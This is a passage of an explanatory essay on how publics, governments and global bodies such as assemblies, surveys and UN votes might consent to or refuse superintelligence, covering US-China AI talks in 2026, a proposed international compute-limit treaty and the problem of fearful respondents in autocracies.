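| The president alone | 20 | 20–60 | 40 inspections |
| A Senate that insists on 50 | 50 | 50–60 | 55 inspections |
| A Senate that insists on 70 | 70 | None | No deal |

In the second row, the Senate's stubbornness gains the president 15 inspections. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator who plainly cannot concede any more often gets better terms than one who can, because the other side must concede or go without a deal. In the third row, the Senate is too stubborn, and both leaders lose an agreement they would have liked.

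A public that refused superintelligence could help an American president negotiate by limiting the deals he could accept. If he could truthfully say that voters would reject any deal with weak inspections, he would have a better chance of getting strong ones. Putnam thought dictators find this harder, since few foreigners believe an entrenched ruler who says his people won't accept something.

China's leaders have partly worked around this problem. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that they sometimes allow anti-foreign protests to show that giving way would be dangerous for them. They let crowds attack American diplomatic buildings in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented protests in 2001, when they wanted to settle a dispute over a collision with an American spy plane. But the protests are believable as pressure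 only if the government would struggle to stop them.

A democratic leader may sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to get approval for it at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection. President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Xi Jinping would not have this problem, so the doubt about an agreement with China is whether he would keep to it after signing.

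### Who punishes a leader for breaking his word

James Fearon, another political scientist, proposed in 1994 that leaders face "audience costs" when they make a public threat or commitment and then back down. Voters may think less of a president who promised to defend an ally and didn't. Foreign governments that know this have more reason to believe his promise. Fearon expected democracies to be more believable than autocracies because democratic leaders are easier to remove.

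Jessica Weeks tested this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) by looking at how often countries resisted when another state threatened or used force against them. If democracies' threats were more credible, their targets should have resisted less often. Weeks found no significant advantage for democracies over most autocracies, including single-party states. She explained that senior officials can punish a leader as effectively as voters can, if they can act together and foreigners can see this. Personal dictatorships were an exception, because a ruler who controls appointments and the secret police can stop officials from uniting against him.

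By her account, the China of the 1990s could make fairly credible commitments. It is more doubtful that Xi's China can, since he has removed so many of the generals and officials who might have held him to his word. However, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed in 2012 that the datasets scholars normally used, including hers, contained few real threats. With better data, they found that democracies' threats were no more successful than other states'. Perhaps neither kind of regime gains much credibility from its domestic audience.

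Even where leaders face audience costs for breaking an agreement, they face them only if the audience learns of the breach. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the few officials who knew would probably be the ones who had approved it, so inspectors would have to discover the breach.

### The nuclear freeze and the Moscow Trust Group

The nuclear freeze movement campaigned for a restraint meant to bind both a democracy and a dictatorship. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify the other's compliance. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That year, ten US states held referendums on the freeze, and voters in nine of them supported it.

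President Ronald Reagan called the nuclear freeze "a very dangerous fraud" that would preserve Soviet advantages. The most common objection was that only Western publics could press their governments, so the campaign would weaken only the West. France's president, François Mitterrand, said in 1983 that pacifism was in the West and the missiles were in the East.

In June 1982, eleven people in Moscow tried to prove the critics wrong by founding the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA, usually called the Moscow Trust Group. They took care not to present themselves as opponents of the Soviet system, and they blamed neither superpower. They proposed mild measures, such as exchanges between ordinary families, and wanted citizens of both countries to join the discussion of disarmament.

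The authorities cut off members' telephones and posted police outside their flats. In August they put the group's best-known founder, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital, where doctors drugged him against his will. Courts sent other members to labour camps or internal exile, one of them after he had collected signatures for a peace appeal. Meanwhile the official Soviet Peace Committee held enormous rallies against American missiles. A foreigner who judged by the size of the crowds would have wrongly concluded that Soviet citizens were free to demand disarmament.

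The critics were right about who could apply pressure but less right about the result. In 1981, partly in response to protesters in Europe, Reagan proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles. Some of his advisers expected Moscow to refuse, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted in 1987. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

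Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that it pushed Reagan into negotiations and that Western activists helped to change Gorbachev's thinking. Others give more credit to Reagan's firmness, since NATO began deploying its missiles in 1983 despite the protests, or to Gorbachev's need to spend less on weapons. The campaign never won a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a weakened version in 1983, but the Senate did not. Reagan won 49 states the following year, although polls found about 70% of Americans in favour of a freeze. The movement probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, and Gorbachev, who was unelected, probably then agreed for reasons of his own.

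In those polls, support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat. Americans' support for a ban on superintelligence might depend just as much on China's conduct. If so, good inspections would help to maintain it.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

The United States and China started to discuss AI's dangers more formally in September 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in New York that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the talks. Before Xi visited the White House four days later, Trump said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*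 (2026).

The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name doesn't mean that either government intends to discuss superintelligence as the Statement defines it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

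The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not specify their content, date or method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), did not use the word "guardrails".

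| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits; next exchange by November | Same purpose; next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump says that he and Xi agreed to make some | Xi says both sides should strengthen communication and coordination on safety risks |
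| Human control (November) | Bessent says that no major military operation should start without a human involved | Xi says that AI should always remain under human control |

Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it was not in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very difficult, because an inspector can count chips but could hardly tell whether an officer had considered a strike or only approved a machine's recommendation.

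The incident channel is more practical, but in mid-November it was not yet working, and the two governments were still relying on direct contact between senior officials (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). The planned agenda is more ambitious. Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help governments agree on what counts as a dangerous model, which they would need to do before they could ban one.

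Neither side has agreed to limit the size or ability of its models, admit inspectors to its data centres or refrain from building superintelligence. Their published AI commitments include no role for the public. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its technology, because the country was at least a year ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad.

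The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. That could make a deal on chips and tariffs harder, but it might help with one on safety, as in Schelling's argument, if enough members of the new Congress wanted strict limits. One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has already called for a ban on superintelligence. In Shenzhen, though, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, which is a poor basis for a ban that might have to last for decades.

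### How a draft prohibition would be checked

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. The researchers warn that even if both countries paused, the next developer would take their place within perhaps a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the pause on others.

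The plan limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are tight. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

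Governments would enforce the limits by controlling the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²². A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, while breaking the outright ban would take either years or many more chips.

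Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could show whether a chip was training a model or only running one. The plan assumes that China and the United States will not trust each other, so it also supports each country's own intelligence-gathering.

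Whistleblowing is the only item on this list that depends directly on political freedom. An engineer in California who reported an illegal training run might lose her job, but one in Hangzhou could face prosecution for revealing state secrets. Under an agreement that treated the United States and China equally, American violations might therefore be detected sooner, and American negotiators would have reason to ask for more inspections to compensate.

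The coalition would also ban some research, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. This part of the plan is harder to verify in any country, since a few people can do the research in an office without using an unusual amount of electricity. Scher and colleagues admit that progress in AI could undermine their proposal and that the political will for it does not exist yet.

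They cite the Statement, including its call for "strong public buy-in", and offer their plan as one form such a prohibition could take. But their proposed halt would last until people had developed and put in place adequate protections against the dangers. This matches the Statement's safety condition but leaves out public buy-in. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

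### Leaving without asking the public

One objection is that a government that doesn't answer to voters could sign an agreement, wait until it was ready to build superintelligence, and then leave. North Korea did much the same with nuclear weapons. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Democracies also leave treaties. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019, each time by a president's decision without a vote in Congress. Voters could have punished either president, but few people choose a candidate because of an arms control treaty. A public can also push its government to leave an agreement, for example if it believes the other side is cheating. Americans could organise to defend a treaty and Chinese people could not, so there is a real difference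 between the regimes, but it is smaller than the objection assumes.

The time a government would need to build a superintelligence after leaving an agreement would restrain it more reliably. Suppose China kept its advanced chips at monitored sites and needed a year to train a superintelligence. If it expelled the inspectors, other governments would know that day and have about a year to respond. Under MIRI's plan, states that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would suppress any AI development that threatened it. A member that left could presumably expect the same treatment. Xi would have to weigh that response, including the likelihood that American companies would restart their own projects, even without public pressure.

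This protection gets weaker as the technology improves. If better algorithms cut the year to three weeks, a government could finish before its rivals had agreed on sanctions. Early warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, and Russia kept the disputed missile. An agreement would be most reliable if governments made it while superintelligence was still far off, when they would also have the least reason to hurry.

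Inspections protect each country from the other's government, but they don't protect people from an agreement between the two governments. If the American and Chinese governments both came to believe that superintelligence was safe, or decided to build it together and share the power, their two votes on the executive council could be enough to end the prohibition. Inspectors would have no violation to report, even if neither government had consulted the public in either country or anywhere else.

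## Global instead of national consent

If only the world's people could lift a prohibition on superintelligence, the United States and China could not agree to end it by themselves. The argument for this rule is that nobody may put other people's lives at serious risk without their permission. Since superintelligence could kill people in every country, building it would require everyone's consent, not only that of the public in the country building it.

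Taken literally, global consent would require about 8 billion people to agree, and one person could keep the prohibition in force forever by refusing. A workable version would give everyone a say and let a large enough majority decide. Minorities lose votes in every democracy, but losing this one could endanger their lives, which losing a vote on taxes usually doesn't.

### The all-affected and all-subjected principles

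Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Foreigners have no democratic way to influence him, so their governments send spies and, in one case, soldiers. A company building superintelligence in Texas would raise the same problem, with more at stake.

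The main objection is that the principle is hard to limit. Who is affected depends on what people decide, so nobody can list the affected people before the vote. Kenyans might hardly notice if Congress banned superintelligence, but they might all die if Congress allowed it. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted this lack of limits in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. As Fung and Gray summarise his position, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them, which could include American farm subsidies. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it defeats the principle's purpose, which was to settle where one public ends and another begins.

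This objection has little force against a vote on superintelligence. Extinction would affect everyone, so even a narrow reading of the principle would include the whole world. The political scientist Mark Warren, who studied Chinese deliberation with Baogang He, defends the principle more generally in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. He treats it as a standard for judging who ought to be included, which can be sound even if no existing institution meets it.

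It is less clear that everyone should have an equal vote. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more votes the more a decision affects them. If extinction would take sixty years of life from a 20-year-old and ten from an 80-year-old, strict proportionality would give the younger person six times as many votes. They also consider a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, which they could divide among decisions as they liked. Someone who feared superintelligence above all could use most of their voting power on that decision. Equal votes are cruder but much easier to check, and every voter would have their life at stake. None of these schemes gives a vote to future generations, who would also be affected.

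The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say only to the people whom a law would bind, which is closer to how states work now. Its main defect is that it leaves out people whom a decision harms but does not bind. For example, an American law that let a company build superintelligence in Texas would not bind people in Kenya, so they would have no say in it, even though the superintelligence could kill them.

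Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that even the all-subjected principle extends beyond national borders, because states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for crimes such as counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would bind a Kenyan engineer as much as an American one, so the principle would give both a say in it. The Kenyan would lose his say if each country made its own rules.

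Goodin adds that both principles concern only who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting. The claim that superintelligence is such a matter comes from the Statement, which makes public buy-in a condition for building it.

### Four ways to ask the world

Nobody has yet asked the world's people whether anyone should build superintelligence. Existing institutions and experiments offer at least four ways to do it.

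| Method | Who takes part | How votes are weighted | Whether people under authoritarian rule can speak freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at the United Nations | 193 governments | One vote per state | No, their government votes for them |
| World referendum or survey | All adults, or a sample of them | One vote per person, if the pollster adjusts for population | Only if answers are secret and critics can campaign |
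| Global citizens' assembly (2021) | 100 people chosen by lot | Places roughly in proportion to population | Partly, and recruitment was difficult |
| Global Dialogues on AI | About 1,000 people online in each round | A sample meant to match the world | Uncertain |

A vote at the United Nations would be the easiest to organise, but it would represent the world's people poorly. In the General Assembly, China and Nauru, which has about 12,000 inhabitants, each have one vote. The 129 least populous members have roughly 8% of the world's people but could form a two-thirds majority. Each government's vote would also count equally, whether or not that government had consulted its citizens.

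A referendum would let people answer for themselves, but the Chinese government would have to allow polling stations, independent observers and a campaign for "no". A survey needs less cooperation from the government. In late 2023 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute helped to survey more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including China, according to its *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* describes another survey that included China and questioned about 1,000 people per country, mostly by telephone.

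If a global survey samples the same number of people in each country, its results need to be weighted by population to represent world opinion, which is easy to do. China has about fifty times as many people as Australia, so a simple average of the two countries' results would count each Australian about fifty times as heavily as each Chinese person. It is harder to correct for the effect of fear on people's answers, for example when a stranger phones a respondent in Chengdu to ask about a national project. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) criticises AI companies for often assuming that surveys capture a diversity of views and their cultural context.

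### One hundred people chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to learn about a subject before they give their opinions, whereas survey respondents may never have thought about it. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which civil society groups organised in 2021, was the first attempt to hold such an assembly for the whole world. Its 100 members met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks.

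The organisers chose the assembly's members in two stages. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, a computer first picked 100 points on the globe at random, using a NASA database of population density so that crowded places were more likely to be picked. Community groups near each point then recruited a handful of candidates, ideally by knocking on doors or talking to people in the street, which produced 675 candidates in total. A second lottery picked one person for each point, so that the group matched the world's population by sex, age, education and attitude to climate change.

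The Global Assembly gave China and India 18 places each and the United States five, according to an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. The research centre that led the evaluation was a founding partner of the Assembly, though none of the evaluators had helped to design it. No places went to a Gulf monarchy. A Chinese organisation, Shimmer SDG Hub, was one of the partners that found local hosts. Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that workers from China, India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo helped to read out the members' declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. People from a closed autocracy such as China can evidently take part in a global assembly, at least on a subject where their government also says it wants action.

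The lottery was not fully random. Curato and colleagues found that hosts in authoritarian settings had trouble approaching strangers about an online political event. Pandemic lockdowns and street crime caused similar problems elsewhere. Some hosts therefore turned to friends or acquaintances, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. A host or translator also often sat with the member during discussions. This may have been reassuring when the topic was climate change, but a Chinese member who wanted to say that the Party could not be trusted with superintelligence might prefer to speak without another person in the room.

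Members' views also narrowed, which should worry anyone planning an assembly on AI. Before the climate assembly began, 32 of its 100 members said climate change was not a global crisis. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed, and hardly any criticism of economic growth. Perhaps the members learned from the evidence, or perhaps the doubters kept quiet. Many members treated the facilitators as teachers, and the experts recorded their talks in advance, which gave members little chance to question them. In an assembly on superintelligence, whoever chose the experts could strongly influence the verdict.

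A hundred people are also too few to measure support precisely. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a vote of 58 to 42 could come from an evenly split world. The organisers hope to hold an assembly of 1,000, which would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

*The Global Climate Assembly* recounts an argument by the political theorist John Dryzek and others that choosing members by lottery avoids the problems of electing a world parliament, and that single-party states such as China might accept a lottery more easily. They may be right, but a government can accept an assembly more readily when it is free to ignore the result. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* notes that early assessments found the assembly had limited impact on climate policy.

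### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consults people about AI more often and more quickly. Its Global Dialogues recruit participants through Prolific, an online research panel, and bring them together on Remesh, a discussion platform, for 15 to 60 minutes (Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*). A typical round includes about 1,000 people from some 70 countries. By the end of 2025, the project had held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in total.

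The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 55% of participants expected AI to make good jobs scarcer, while 53% expected it to improve their community's well-being. It also found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The last figure is hard to interpret for countries like China, where people directly elect representatives only at the township and county levels. The index does not report how many participants live there.

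An online panel such as Prolific's also leaves out people who are offline, about 2.2 billion by the International Telecommunication Union's count. Most of them are poor, and superintelligence would endanger them as much as anyone on the panel. The Dialogues are more useful for finding out how and why opinion is changing than for deciding whether people worldwide have consented.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute promised to take account of the public's views in the Project's earlier consultations. A company can keep that promise and still go ahead if most participants say no.

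### The United Nations in July 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (unrelated to the Project's Dialogues) in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first forum with a General Assembly mandate where every government, along with companies, academics and civil society, could discuss how to govern AI. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

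The UN had received more than 1,500 written submissions in the preceding months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). The organisations and individuals who wrote in were not a random sample of the public, but the difference is still a reason to doubt that a vote of governments would match a vote of their citizens.

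Governments also disagreed about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law. Japan's statement also left out rights, so the divide did not simply follow regime type. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), by contrast, listed human rights among the concerns participants stressed.

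The meeting set no limits on superintelligence. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired it, called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not "stop the innovation", according to Donmez (2026), *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. According to EJIL: Talk!, wider access to AI is the subject most likely to produce commitments. Wider access would help many countries, but it has little to do with people's power to refuse a dangerous technology.

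The UN launched a separate commission on AI that week. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or academia (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

### Why a world majority could still be false

A world vote, however well organised, would still include everyone who is afraid to answer honestly. The share of the world's people who live in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues. The previous edition of their report put the share at 72%, according to Democracy Without Borders. India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan, four of the world's five most populous countries, are classed as autocracies.

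Suppose a survey finds that 85% of people in autocracies and 30% of everyone else want superintelligence built. Since 74% of people live in autocracies, worldwide support would be 0.74 × 85 + 0.26 × 30, or about 71%. This may overstate real support, because some respondents may be hiding their views, as list experiments suggest many Chinese people do when asked about their government. The next table reduces the reported support in autocracies to allow for this.

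| Correction for fear | Support in autocracies | World total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 70.7% |
| 25 points in closed autocracies only | 60% in closed, 85% in electoral | 63.7% |
| 25 points in all autocracies | 60% | 52.2% |
| 30 points in all autocracies | 55% | 48.5% |

Changing the correction by five points turns a majority into a minority. Using the older figure of 72% hardly changes this, since the total would be about 70% without a correction and about 52% and 48% with the two larger corrections.

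The larger corrections are probably too severe, because the Chinese experiments asked about the Party and not about AI. People in electoral autocracies such as India can also usually criticise a technology without much risk. Correcting only the figures for closed autocracies, where 28% of the world's people live, leaves a majority of 64%. But nobody has measured how far people in any of these countries would hide their views on superintelligence. Polls could also understate support for superintelligence if a government opposed it and its citizens were afraid to say they wanted it.

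One way to avoid the problem would be to count only people who can answer freely. In this example, support would then be 30% and the prohibition would stay. However, about a quarter of the world's people would decide for everyone, and most of those excluded would lose their say because of governments they never chose.

A fairer rule would count everyone but require two majorities, one in the whole world and one among people who can safely say no. The second majority would be a check on the first, showing whether people approve when they have nothing to fear. It would also give the public in democracies a veto that the public in autocracies didn't have. This is unequal, but the veto could only keep a prohibition on superintelligence in place, not expose anyone to it.

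### Thresholds and national vetoes

A higher threshold could also compensate for some dishonest answers. If support in autocracies might be overstated by 25 points, the world total might be overstated by 0.74 × 25, or 18.5 points. A reported total of at least 68.5% would then be needed to be confident of a real majority. If the overstatement in autocracies might be 30 points, the required total rises to about 72%.

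Voters have accepted such thresholds before. In British Columbia, 57% voted for a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had recommended, but the change needed 60% and failed (Mehr Demokratie's *What's next for deliberative democracy?*). A high threshold makes more sense for superintelligence, which would be harder to reverse than a new electoral system. But if superintelligence could safely cure major diseases, a minority of 30% could keep those cures from everyone else. The organisers would have to fix the threshold before the vote, because otherwise a government that saw 64% support would be tempted to set it at 60%.

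Some countries might want a veto. A country with no AI companies would share the danger of superintelligence but might receive few of the benefits, and a veto would let it bargain for more. But if each of the 193 countries had a veto, the prohibition would probably never end. If each had a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. This is only a rough guide, because governments influence one another. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among all the members was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reports. In an authoritarian state, the ruler would hold the veto and could sell it for chips or cheap loans without asking his people.

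Switzerland uses a compromise for constitutional changes, which need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A global version would require a majority of people and a majority of countries. It would stop a few large countries from outvoting the small ones, but it would not guard against falsified support, because 92 of the 179 countries that V-Dem classifies are autocracies. A proposal could pass both tests without any democracy's approval.

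### Who would enforce a refusal

If a global vote rejected superintelligence, the UN could do little to enforce the result. The General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, can each veto its decisions. Enforcing a global refusal against either country would require a treaty that both had accepted.

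Many people would also distrust an enforcement body led by the United States and China. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, not including China, more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States or China.

Other countries do have some power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments treated the world's refusal as binding, they could stop supplying anyone who defied it. But Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence against China, so cutting off American companies would put its security at risk. The embargo would also come too late if a developer already had enough chips to finish building superintelligence.
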